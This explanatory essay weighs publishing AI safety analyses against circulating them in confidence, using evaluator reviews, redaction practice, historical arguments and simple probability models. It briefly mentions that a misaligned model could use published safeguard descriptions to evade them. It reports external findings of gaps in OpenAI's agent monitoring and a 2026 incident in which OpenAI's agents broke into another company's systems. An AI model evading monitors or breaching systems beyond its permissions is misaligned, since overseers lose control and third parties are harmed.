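# Publishing AI safety analyses or circulating them in confidence, and what each does to policy

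## What AI safety analyses are and who gets to read them

An AI safety analysis is a document that assesses the risks of an AI system or proposes a way to reduce them. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), write many of these documents. Outside testers, government institutes, universities and think tanks write most of the rest. The writers usually hope to change a law, an official decision, or the way a company runs its own systems, so they have to decide who will read the work.

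People in the field disagree about how widely to share these analyses. Some would publish everything. Others would share the analysis in confidence with a few officials and experts who can act on it. Others would publish the reasoning but withhold details that could help someone do harm. The best choice may well depend on the kind of document.

### The documents

A risk report is a developer's own account of the dangers its models pose and of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. The company's specialists draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. The report must describe the threats they considered, the test results and the safeguards, and explain whether the benefits of the models justify the remaining risk.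 Regulators, investors and rival companies all have obvious reasons to read it.

A safety case is a narrower kind of analysis, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main reader is whoever has to approve that use, such as a board or a regulator. A change such as a jump in a model's abilities can invalidate a safety case, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses a proposal that developers should report again when this happens.

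Evaluators are outside bodies that test a developer's models or safeguards. The best known is METR, a nonprofit. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Evaluators also review what developers write about themselves. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Evaluators now do some of this work through embedded assessment, in which they get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

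Incident reports record what has already gone wrong. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) defines them to include security breaches and near-misses as well as accidents. Developers often write these reports against a legal deadline. California's law allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Other developers with the same weakness could learn the most from a report, but they may never see it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

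Forecasts estimate what future models will be able to do and what might follow. Policy proposals recommend a rule or practice, and their writers most want officials to read them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), for example, recommends that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Such proposals seldom contain anything secret, but forecasts might. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) puts capability forecasts in a "gray area" for sharing between governments, because an estimate of how someone could misuse a model may give a malicious reader a reason to pursue it.

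### Seven audiences for one finding

Suppose an evaluator at an AI developer discovers that the company's monitoring system misses part of what its AI agents do. The evaluator writes down where the gap is, how long it has been there and how to close it, and then has to decide who receives the document.

If a safety analysis is published in full, any researcher can check its reasoning, other developers can check their own systems for any gap it describes, and legislators can cite it. Anyone who wants to exploit the gap can read it too. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues add that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could use a description of the safeguards to evade them. Even full publication may not give the public all the evidence it needs. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had not asked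 it to comment on any specific redactions, yet the section relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including an internal survey of staff.

If the author publishes the analysis with cuts, the public learns that the gap existed and how serious the evaluator thought it was, but not where to find it. Marking the cuts at least lets readers know what to ask about, since an argument with unmarked cuts looks complete. When Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, it removed an appendix and showed the removal in the table of contents.

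If a public summary says only that the monitoring had weaknesses and that the company has repaired them, journalists can ask questions, but an outside engineer can't judge the repair. Something close to this happened in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Over three weeks that summer, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

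Managed access means a developer or an archive releases the full document to applicants it has vetted. A university group with access could repeat the test and perhaps design a better monitor, but it could not show its readers the evidence. The arrangement also reaches only people who know enough to apply.

Regulators are the only readers who can order the company to close the gap, if the law gives them that power. They can also compare the finding with what other companies have told them. The public has to trust regulators to act, and companies have to trust them to keep the document secure. Thurnherr observes that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Companies may tell a government institute less the next time if it shares too freely and has no power to compel disclosure.

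Experts chosen to review an analysis can say whether the evaluator's conclusion follows from the evidence. What happens next depends on the terms of their review. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) then published a review that also covered the redactions. Some terms are stricter. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessment team and choose which employees the team may speak to.

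If the document stays with staff, the engineers who run the monitor can still fix it, probably faster than anyone else could arrange. Anthropic closed one monitoring fault less than 24 hours after METR identified it. Employees can also object if managers do nothing, which is one reason it matters that Anthropic promises to show uncut Risk Reports to at least 200 of them. But nothing changes outside the company. Another developer with the same gap doesn't learn about it. *Unmitigated?* (2026) makes the more general point that outsiders cannot distinguish a careful company that keeps quiet from a careless one.

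A single analysis often reaches several of these audiences at once, in different versions. Who should receive it can also depend on timing. Thurnherr treats test results as more sensitive before a model's release than afterward, and the evaluator in the invented case could reasonably send the full document to the company now and to everyone else once the gap is closed.

### Four reasons for withholding

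Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it could be useful to malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A developer may also want to avoid embarrassment or legal trouble, and to keep its advisers frank, though it is less likely to mention these two reasons. All four reasons can apply to the same page of the invented document, but each would justify cutting a different line.

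The risk of misuse is a strong reason to leave out the exact location of the gap while it is open, but a much weaker one once it is fixed, unless other companies have the same problem.

Trade secrets are a reason to cut the description of the company's infrastructure. Disclosure would harm the company and benefit its rivals, so a regulator or an expert under a duty of secrecy could safely read the passage. But the same passage may be needed to judge the danger. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a person with knowledge of past dealings with the developers described arguments and redactions arising from this overlap between trade secrets and safety information.

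The document might also record that the gap stayed open for five months and that a manager knew. Disclosing this would not help an attacker or a competitor, but it could damage the company's reputation. Charnock, Williams and colleagues also warn that a document shared with outsiders may have to be disclosed in legal proceedings. Such exposure is nevertheless a large part of public accountability, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers should have no right to cut findings merely because they are unfavourable. But Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues note that pressure to publish may discourage a developer from examining its own practices too closely, in which case such findings would never be written down.

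The harm from publishing frank advice comes later. If an engineer tells an evaluator in an interview that she has never trusted the monitor, publishing the remark might do no damage in itself, but her colleagues will be more careful in the next interview. Charnock, Williams and colleagues think that just having evaluators present could lead employees to censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere, so keeping interviews from the public may not be enough to keep people candid.

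The reasons for withholding material should be kept separate because they call for different remedies. Delaying publication deals with much of the misuse problem, a confidentiality agreement protects most trade secrets, and leaving out the engineer's name may be enough to protect her. The public has little reason to accept a cut made to avoid embarrassment, but a passage blacked out as "sensitive" could have been cut for any of these reasons.

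The vocabulary of the misuse argument comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he defines an information hazard as "a risk that arises from the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" where the information may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. The harm can be to a private interest, and Bostrom's catalogue has entries for intellectual property and embarrassment. So a developer can truthfully call a finding an information hazard without having shown that the public would be better off not knowing. Bostrom set out only to list the harms of information and declined to weigh them against its benefits.

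His most useful distinction here is between data hazards and idea hazards. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general thought, such as that fission could power a bomb, which may be all a capable team needs. Redaction suits data hazards, so in the monitoring case an editor can remove the location of the gap. But a skilled adversary who reads that a gap exists still knows that it is worth searching for.

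Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to facts that are already public causes harm. Keeping quiet doesn't always prevent this, because clumsy attempts to suppress a topic can also draw attention to it.

### What counts as a policy outcome

A policy outcome is a change in a law, an official decision or a developer's binding practice. Headlines, citations and invitations to testify are forms of attention, which may or may not lead to a policy outcome. In the invented case, the finding would have a policy outcome if the company adopted a binding rule that all agent activity must pass through the monitor, or if a regulator ordered it to do so. A patch to the monitor would be welcome but marginal, since nothing would oblige the company to keep it.

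Showing that the finding caused the outcome is much harder. *Whose Risks Count?* cites an encouraging precedent from US mining, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Researchers studying that change had a rule with a starting date and injuries to count, but people who write AI safety analyses usually have neither a dated rule nor an outcome they can count.

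Confidential advice leaves little record. An official who changes her mind after a private briefing doesn't have to write down why, and the person who briefed her may have promised not to tell. Advice that fails to persuade stays hidden too, so claims of quiet influence are hard to check.

Published work leaves a record, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other events at the time, as embedded assessment shows. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and in August METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed; the paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues appeared the same month. Developers also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.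 Anthropic announced access for METR on 15 October, mentioning both its own commitment and the Accord. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The August investigation may have helped bring about these arrangements, but the break-in alone might have been enough.

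The last difficulty is that nobody assigns analyses to channels at random. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suspect that developers may be more willing to commission a voluntary review when they expect a good result. Authors also choose their channel, and those who can phone a minister may do that instead of publishing. Any simple comparison of the two channels therefore partly measures the authors' connections.

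The seriousness of a finding can distort the comparison just as badly. In a hypothetical set of 100 findings, 20 are grave and 80 are minor. Grave findings bring a policy change 80 per cent of the time and minor ones 10 per cent, whether they are published or sent in confidence. Authors send 15 of the grave findings and 20 of the minor ones in confidence, and publish the other 65. The confidential findings produce 14 changes out of 35, or 40 per cent, and the published ones 10 out of 65, or about 15 per cent. Confidential circulation looks more than twice as effective, even though the example assumes that the channel makes no difference.

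## The case for publishing in full

Because policy outcomes are hard to compare, people who favour publishing in full argue mainly from how institutions make mistakes. They think secrecy cuts an institution off from the critics who would correct it. Confidential work could then go well for a while and slowly get worse without anyone outside being able to tell.

### Cherished errors

The best-known version of the argument is *The Weapon of Openness*, an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor and former chairman of a research laboratory. He asked how the United States should develop military technology during a long peacetime rivalry. He used "openness" to mean "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". He accepted that this access helps adversaries too, but thought it would help a democracy more.

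An ordinary error, in his terms, is one that people can correct without embarrassing anybody powerful, while a cherished error is one that powerful people want to keep because their money, prestige or political position depends on it. In open science, critics attack cherished errors in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, critics can't recruit outside allies, so the side with more political strength usually wins, though everyone still argues in technical language. Secrecy also hinders new ideas, because an inventor often has to persuade people outside a hierarchy before anyone inside it will listen.

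A developer could easily hold on to a mistaken belief that its monitoring works, since the release of a model may depend on that belief. An engineer who doubts the monitoring can tell her manager, but if the analysis is confidential, she can't show the evidence to a university group and seek its support.

Kantrowitz thought secrecy had worked in the Second World War because the new scientific organisations recruited people who wouldn't tolerate its abuse. But he expected the early gains to fade over the years, as some staff used secrecy to hide failures or beat a rival agency, and colleagues saw them get away with it and copied them. If he was right, a confidential review body will look best in its first few years, which is probably when people decide whether to keep it.

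He offered little evidence for the decay and few examples of it, and he admitted that researchers like him start with a strong bias towards openness because they are rewarded for publishing. Private companies develop most of their products in secret and many do well, perhaps because competitors punish their mistakes. The National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, had worked in secret for some two decades and still knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers years before academics published it. Secrecy could still do harm even if the harm didn't grow over time, because an institution might miss errors at a steady rate, though it might reasonably accept that in exchange for security.

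Kantrowitz made a stronger argument about open research on codes. A former director of the same agency had objected to such research because a handful of mathematicians with no access to secrets might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz answered that if a small open programme could find weaknesses that the best secret programmes abroad would miss, it might also find weaknesses that the American one had missed.

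Even so, he didn't want to publish everything. He thought submarine positions should stay secret. For missile defence, he proposed open research on the general problem of telling a warhead from a decoy, while the designs of actual decoys stayed classified.

### Total Research Transparency

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, made a far more radical proposal in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, a plan for the United States and China to agree to delay superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at everything) from about 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of its six authors, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, he listed transparency as the plan's second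 principle, after buying time. The group most wants to avoid losing control of AI and concentrating power in a few hands, two dangers it had already cited as objections to secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*.

The proposal, called Total Research Transparency, covers much more than safety analyses, since companies would release the research that anyone could use to write one.

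Companies would still own their data centres, but they would do all frontier research at special sites, where American and Chinese auditors would make sure every activity was recorded. A locked store at each site would hold the model weights, some of the training data and some technical settings, and no human could look inside it. A second store would hold everything else, including the code and the models' written reasoning. Outsiders couldn't browse it, but anyone could request an item from it, and whatever left the site would also go into a free public archive. Members of the public could buy computing time at the site and run experiments on the newest models, even partly trained ones.

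One safeguard against theft of the model weights would be to limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. A one-terabyte file would then take nearly 12 days to get out, even if it used the whole allowance, which would give auditors time to notice the theft. The limit is meant as only one layer of defence.

They compare this proposal with three others:

| Proposal | What outsiders could learn | Share of algorithms likely to leak (authors' guess) |
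|---|---|---|
| Total Research Transparency | Nearly everything except the weights and some data | about 67% |
| Filtered Transparency | What auditors report, after redaction | about 47% |
| Algorithmic Security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors stay on site and may not communicate with anyone outside | about 14% |
| Shut it all down | Nothing new, because large-scale AI research stops | no estimate |

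"Algorithms" here are methods of building and training models, which a covert project could copy. Even full transparency wouldn't give away all recent progress, because some of it, such as huge collections of training material, is hard to carry off. Filtered Transparency leaks a good deal because researchers remember the ideas they work with. If the guesses are right, moving from redacted reports to full publication would increase the share of new methods given away by only 20 percentage points. The authors stress that the figures are very rough and that they are not security experts. *Additional research for Plan A* also says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

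*Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, reports two reasons for rejecting a permanent shutdown: it would probably fall apart within years or decades, and it couldn't stop every covert project in the meantime.

The argument for full transparency over the two more secretive options is that bad regulation is a greater danger than leaks. Under the proposed plan, governments have to decide which abilities are too dangerous to build, which new designs to ban, and whether a developer's safety case is good enough. A mistake could affect every frontier project at once. The plan addresses leaks mainly by steering companies towards improving models with more computing power instead of new methods, so that there are fewer methods to leak.

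If a failure of regulation and a successful covert project would be equally bad, full transparency is worth choosing when it lowers the chance of the first by more than it raises the chance of the second. The leak figures aren't enough to settle this, because an extra 20 points of leaked algorithms might raise a covert project's chance of success by one point or by ten, depending largely on whether the project can get enough chips.

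People will also disagree because they fear different things. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo ranked the problems he wants to prevent, putting loss of control first and terrorists with biological weapons fifth. Anyone who reversed that order would have much more reason to worry about what outsiders could do with published research.

One reader who commented on *AI 2040 Plan A* objected that nobody could undo the policy once it was in force. Another thought that newly published techniques could make existing open-weight models, which anyone can download, dangerously capable. Both objections are weaker against publishing a risk report, which doesn't have to explain how to build anything. *AI 2040 Plan A* also acknowledges that companies may avoid tests if they can't hide embarrassing results, and that problem does apply to risk reports. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues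 raised a similar worry about self-examination.

### How many readers a flaw can escape

The main reason given for full transparency is that outsiders could find mistakes in safety cases. A simple model, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how much the number of readers could matter. Suppose that a safety case has a serious flaw and that each reader independently has a 0.1 chance of finding it. The probability that *n* readers all miss it is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 59 per cent for five readers and 0.5 per cent for 50.

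An official who has to approve the safety case needs a slightly different number. If nobody has found a flaw, how likely is it that there is one anyway? A clean review can mean that the case is sound, which has probability 0.8, or that it has a flaw and every reader missed it, which has probability 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ. So by Bayes' rule:

chance that a flaw remains = (0.2 × 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.8)

With five readers the chance is 0.118 ÷ 0.918, or about 13 per cent. The official started at 20 per cent, so a clean report from five reviewers should reassure her only a little. With 50 readers the chance is about 0.13 per cent, or one in 780.

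METR's work on its Frontier Risk Report gives one recent indication of whether outsiders catch such errors, though how often they do is a question for the historical record. Ajeya Cotra, who led the work, describes it in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. METR had to show in advance how each question to the companies was relevant to the risk of misaligned AI, so it couldn't simply ask them to describe their training in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the answers. When the redactions were finished and the group could talk to more of its peers, "a whole host of new considerations and framings" came up.

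This supports the idea that a small group misses things. But Cotra doesn't say whether any of the new considerations overturned a conclusion, and the help came from a wider circle of informed peers, so a larger confidential review might have produced many of the same comments.

The model also depends heavily on the readers being independent. Suppose that 30 per cent of serious flaws rest on an assumption that every reader shares, and so none can see. They might all assume, for example, that an AI system behaves the same way in tests as in use. The chance that a serious flaw remains is then 15 per cent with five readers and 7 per cent with 50. Adding thousands more who share the assumption would hardly lower it further. But if 25 of the 50 don't share it, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent.

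Publishing a safety analysis opens it to people who would never have been on a list of confidential reviewers. This matters because whoever draws up such a list probably shares some assumptions with the people on it. But an organiser who is aware of this problem can choose very different reviewers, while a published report may attract only people who already think alike.

They also have to read it closely. If 50 people download a report and three of them study it closely, those three miss the flaw 73 per cent of the time, and the chance that a flaw remains is about 15 per cent, compared with 13 per cent after review by five assigned reviewers. Under these assumptions, publication does better than the small confidential review only if more than one in ten of the people who download the report study it closely.

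Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of chemical emissions from individual American plants, to inform people living nearby. Jasanoff (2006) writes in *Transparency in Public Science* that ordinary citizens couldn't interpret the data until specialist organisations translated it for them. "Mere disclosure is not enough," she concludes. An AI developer that publishes a long technical appendix could fail its readers in much the same way, so people who want everything published should also want someone to fund experts to read and explain it.

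### Officials with nobody else to ask

Another problem with small confidential groups is their membership. Officials who regulate frontier AI need technical advice, and most of the people with the latest evidence work for the companies those officials regulate. If the officials may not share that evidence with anyone else, they have to take advice from people who stand to lose money if the rules are strict. Even an honest adviser may give more weight to the evidence that her company's safeguards work.

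*AI 2040* says the situation improves somewhat if officials can also consult academics and rival companies in confidence. A rival has good reason to point out that a competitor is being reckless. But all the companies may share an interest in avoiding rules for the whole industry, and officials still have to pick the right experts. Publication removes this last problem because critics can respond without being invited.

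Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that outsiders had only OpenAI's word to rely on when judging whether the model was safe to release. It welcomed pre-release testing by government institutes and outside evaluators, but thought this of limited use if the testers can't verify that a model is safe and the company doesn't have to listen to them. Publication could help testers verify safety, but requiring companies to listen to them would take a law or a binding agreement.

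A company that publishes its own report still has a conflict of interest, because it chose which evidence to include. METR encountered this problem when it reviewed a section of an Anthropic report that relied on an unpublished staff survey. *AI 2040* would avoid this problem by opening the research records themselves, so that critics could look for evidence the company had left out.

They add that regulators can behave badly too. An official might punish a company she dislikes, or a company might complain of persecution when she was only enforcing the law. A judge or journalist who can't see the evidence has no good way to tell which happened. Outside critics have their own interests, and some will work for competitors, but if the evidence is public, an official can check their objections herself or ask someone else to.

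### Common knowledge

Publication also changes what people know about each other's knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose three legislators would each support an unpopular safety rule if they expected the other two to support it. An evaluator briefs them separately on a finding and convinces all three. Each may still hold back, because she doesn't know what the others heard or what they made of it. If the evaluator publishes the finding and it becomes widely known, each legislator has much less to guess about. A joint confidential briefing would also work for three people, but not for a whole parliament, the courts and every developer in two countries.

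*AI 2040 Plan A* applies similar reasoning to companies. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in text that people can read, which makes them easier to monitor. But each developer has a motive to explore designs whose reasoning people can't read, in case a rival does so first. If all research were public, each developer could see that the others weren't exploring such designs, and would have to share any advantage it gained by exploring them itself. One commenter thought the paper exaggerated this effect, since the first company to use a discovery would still profit from being first.

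The same openness helps with enforcement. A company that wants to break an agreement on training can study a small team of government auditors and try to outwit it, but it can't easily predict what thousands of strangers will look for in its records. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that regulators also wouldn't have to write a rule for every borderline case, because with so many informed people watching, outsiders could object when a company broke the spirit of the rules.

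Common knowledge can also make matters worse. In the *AI 2040* scenario, researchers see a way to build models that keep learning while in use. Companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice and argue in public about whether anyone should pursue it. The debate brings out a serious problem for safety cases, which depend on studying a model before release. But anyone running a covert project learns of the discovery at the same time as everyone else.

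### Whether the loudest critic wins

A sceptic might reply that readers in a public debate don't respond independently, as the model assumes. Frightening claims spread further than careful ones, and an official who gets 50 comments may pay most attention to whoever has the largest following. Publishing could then bring her more criticism but worse advice.

Kantrowitz thought that secrecy often caused this problem. Officials had classified the methods an enemy might use to defeat American missile defence. The public debate continued, but it became a contest between rival authorities who each claimed to know what the secret evidence meant. People who could not see the evidence could judge these authorities only by their reputations.

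The broad public summary of OpenAI's monitoring review let readers argue about whether to trust the company but gave them little basis for arguing about the monitor. Withholding an analysis seldom stops the debate, so it makes little sense to compare a noisy public debate with no debate at all.

Secret institutions also reward things other than accuracy. Kantrowitz observed that their members gain status from access to deeper secrets. An adviser who depends on that access has a reason not to annoy the people who grant it.

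An official might sort good criticism from bad by looking for agreement among people who worked separately. Suppose that, in the earlier example, each of the 50 readers also has a 0.05 chance of raising a mistaken objection. The official can expect two or three mistaken objections, probably about different things, and, if there is a serious flaw, about five reports of it. This method fails if the readers copy one another or share a false belief, as they often do on social media. Publication would work better if she could collect written comments before the critics had read each other's.

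It also helps if the published work is specific enough to be wrong. Kokotajlo's group writes out its plans year by year for this reason, which it calls "scenario scrutiny". He told Lawfare that many plans turn out not to work when someone works through what it would take to carry them out. By early August, less than a month after *AI 2040* came out, he had a possible regret about his own plan. Almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the United States and China make a deal, and he now thought that serious American regulation should probably come first. He didn't say whether a critic had pointed this out.

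## The case for confidential circulation

Unlike a scenario about 2040, a description of a gap in a company's monitoring system could help someone exploit it. Confidential circulation gives the people who could close the gap a head start. Its supporters also expect companies and advisers to share more with readers who won't publish it. They think a few conclusions do harm as soon as the wrong people know them, even with the details removed.

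### A head start for defenders

Anthropic gave defenders this kind of head start in April 2026, when people worried that new models could find long-overlooked weaknesses in important software. It offered its Mythos model first to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences before such technology became widely available, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).

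The same reasoning applies to documents. Suppose the company with the monitoring gap needs 30 days to close it, and an attacker who reads about it needs 10 days to exploit it. Publishing at once leaves the company exposed for 20 days. Telling the engineers now and the public on day 30 avoids that exposure, unless an attacker finds the gap some other way or a reader leaks the document. If each reader independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is 18 per cent with 20 readers and 63 per cent with 100. Confidentiality therefore works best when a few people can make the repair, and much less well when every developer has the same gap and hundreds of engineers need to know.

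Developers may also tell each other things they wouldn't tell the public, such as faults in their own models that would attract bad press. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, exists partly to help developers share safety research privately, and it has arranged an agreement among them to do so. The agreement's full text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how anyone would enforce it.

Sharing safety analyses privately removes the fear of bad publicity, but developers still compete with each other. A developer may keep a safety method to itself because customers pay more for reliable models, or because the method would also make a rival's model more capable. In either case, it would least want rivals to see the method. A trusted intermediary could perhaps decide which details to pass on. University researchers would still be excluded, and might spend months repeating work developers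 had already done.

### Four old arguments for closed advice

Governments defended confidential advice long before AI. *Toward an Open Advisory System* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) sets out four arguments that American officials had used to keep science advice secret. It appeared soon after Congress passed a law requiring federal advisory committees to announce their meetings. The two physicists wanted more openness, but they thought each argument had some merit and answered each separately.

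Officials said that secrecy protected advisers from pressure and retaliation. President Eisenhower refused to release the Gaither report, a study of American military preparedness, arguing that presidents could assemble such groups only if their advice stayed confidential. Yet members of the committee were pressing him to release a version without the military secrets. A panel on the safety of underground nuclear tests also recommended that the government publish its report, which came out only three days before one of the tests. Primack and von Hippel thought that presidents mainly wanted to keep critics from using the advice against them.

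Advisers did sometimes suffer for their work. Some Columbia University physicists received threatening calls and hate mail because their advisory group had worked on weapons for the war in Indochina. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the atomic bomb project, lost his security clearance in 1954, and many scientists believed that military opponents of his advice were behind it. Such opponents already knew what he had advised, so keeping it from the public would have done little to protect him. Primack and von Hippel replied that people who help to make government decisions should answer for them publicly, and that support from other scientists and the public is an adviser's best protection. If an adviser has reason to fear her employer, they would choose a different adviser. That is harder in AI because so many experts work for developers.

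A second argument was that officials and advisers need to talk frankly. Primack and von Hippel conceded that giving the public access to every discussion would be disruptive and would inhibit people. But they pointed out that if officials shut out the press and public entirely, the only outsiders they hear from will be large campaign donors and other well-connected people. They proposed separating the facts from the deliberation. They cited two court rulings, one of them on a secret report about a supersonic airliner, which held that the government could withhold factual information only if it was "inextricably intertwined" with policy-making.

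Under this distinction, an evaluator could publish her test results and keep her conversation with the minister private. The distinction is less useful for a judgement such as "I don't think this team would report a serious failure", which is partly evidence and partly advice. Experiments could test whether people become less candid before an audience, but Primack and von Hippel offered none.

Primack and von Hippel accepted that the government should protect military information that could help an enemy, but thought it protected far too much. In 1970 a task force of the Defense Department's own science advisers estimated that the department could cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 per cent. Officials who withheld too much faced no penalty. Primack and von Hippel therefore wanted Congress to set up an independent board with the power to rule on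 disputed documents. A similar board could work for AI, though it would have to understand the hazards well enough to overrule the people who first identified them.

The remaining argument was about trade secrets and personal privacy. Drug regulators closed meetings about the safety of particular drugs, and the Atomic Energy Commission closed discussions of reactor safety systems. Primack and von Hippel were unsure whether committees should discuss the merits of individual scientists' grant proposals in public, but they had no such doubt about drugs and reactors. They thought the public interest in safety was so great that officials shouldn't tolerate secrecy, and that Congress should change the law if necessary.

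That reply is strong where a company needs a licence, because a drug maker that refuses to hand over its data can't sell the drug. But AI developers volunteer much of what they share. If a government institute promised to publish everything it received, a developer could send less, as Thurnherr warned. So the best argument for confidentiality today may be that governments haven't yet given themselves the power to demand the evidence, and that argument would become much weaker if they did.

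### One optimist among ten

None of these four arguments covers a finding that several groups hold at once. If any one of them can publish it, the group most eager to publish effectively decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many releases even if every group is trying to serve the common good.

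In their model, releasing the finding has some true value, and each of *n* groups estimates it with a random error of its own. If the true value is negative, each group has a probability *p* of mistakenly thinking it positive, so:

chance that at least one group releases it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose ten groups have independently found the same dangerous weakness, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging that publishing would be good. All ten judge correctly with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so at least one group publishes the finding the other 40 per cent of the time. If the groups had agreed to publish only when at least six were in favour, they would publish it about 3 times in a million.

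Like the earlier model of readers checking a safety case, this one assumes that errors are independent. If there were a 1 per cent chance that the same faulty test misled all ten groups, the majority would release the finding at least 1 per cent of the time. That is over 3,000 times as often as with independent errors, but still far below 40 per cent.

To hold such a vote, the groups have to know about each other, and they can't find each other by publishing the weakness. Confidential circulation has a good case here because it lets the groups compare their reasons before anyone does something irreversible. Bostrom and colleagues cite the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to pause experiments that combined genetic material from different organisms, and who kept to the pause until a conference the next year produced guidelines.

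A group that can't contact the others can still be more cautious by asking what it should believe if it were the only one in favour, much as a sensible bidder at an auction allows for the chance that she will win only because she has overestimated the prize. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone group should act on any estimate above zero. With two groups, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, for one above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a later reply, therefore argues that the curse afflicts only those who act alone and ignore their own fallibility.

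The same mathematics applies if any one group can block a release. Suppose all ten groups must consent to publishing a finding that people ought to see, such as a common fault that every developer could easily repair, and each group has a 0.05 chance of wrongly objecting. At least one group will veto publication 40 per cent of the time. If six votes out of ten were enough, the groups would fail to publish only about 6 times in 100,000. Bostrom and colleagues compare the unanimity rule with the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution.

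Confidential circulation can easily create vetoes of this kind. A joint report on several developers may need approval from every company in it, so one nervous legal department could stop it. Supporters of secrecy can reply that a group can reverse a mistaken veto later, while nobody can recall a published document. But the delay does harm if developers go on releasing models with the fault the report describes.

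Bostrom and colleagues also raise the awkward case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the other people with access would presumably have voted against the leak, and many people now think he was right. They concede that past unilateral action may have done more good than harm, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, makes this its main objection. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that we may remember the successes better than the failures, or that outsiders should have had a vote. Giving outsiders a vote is difficult when a finding is hazardous, because they would have to learn the finding before they could vote on it.

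### When rivals know how close they are

A finding about what a model can do may also cause harm by making a rival hurry, even if it doesn't help an attacker. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled this effect in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published an earlier version as *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

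Two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with some level of capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety, on a scale from 0 to 1. What is left is its performance in the race. The state with the better performance is more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on a number *m*, which the paper calls decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × lead in performance))

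With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if it is 10, and 99 per cent if it is 50. The winner then uses the technology. If it chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster. Each state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 whichever state causes it, and its rival's safe victory at 1 − *η*, where *η* (eta) measures how much it minds losing. When *η* is 1, a state finds its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

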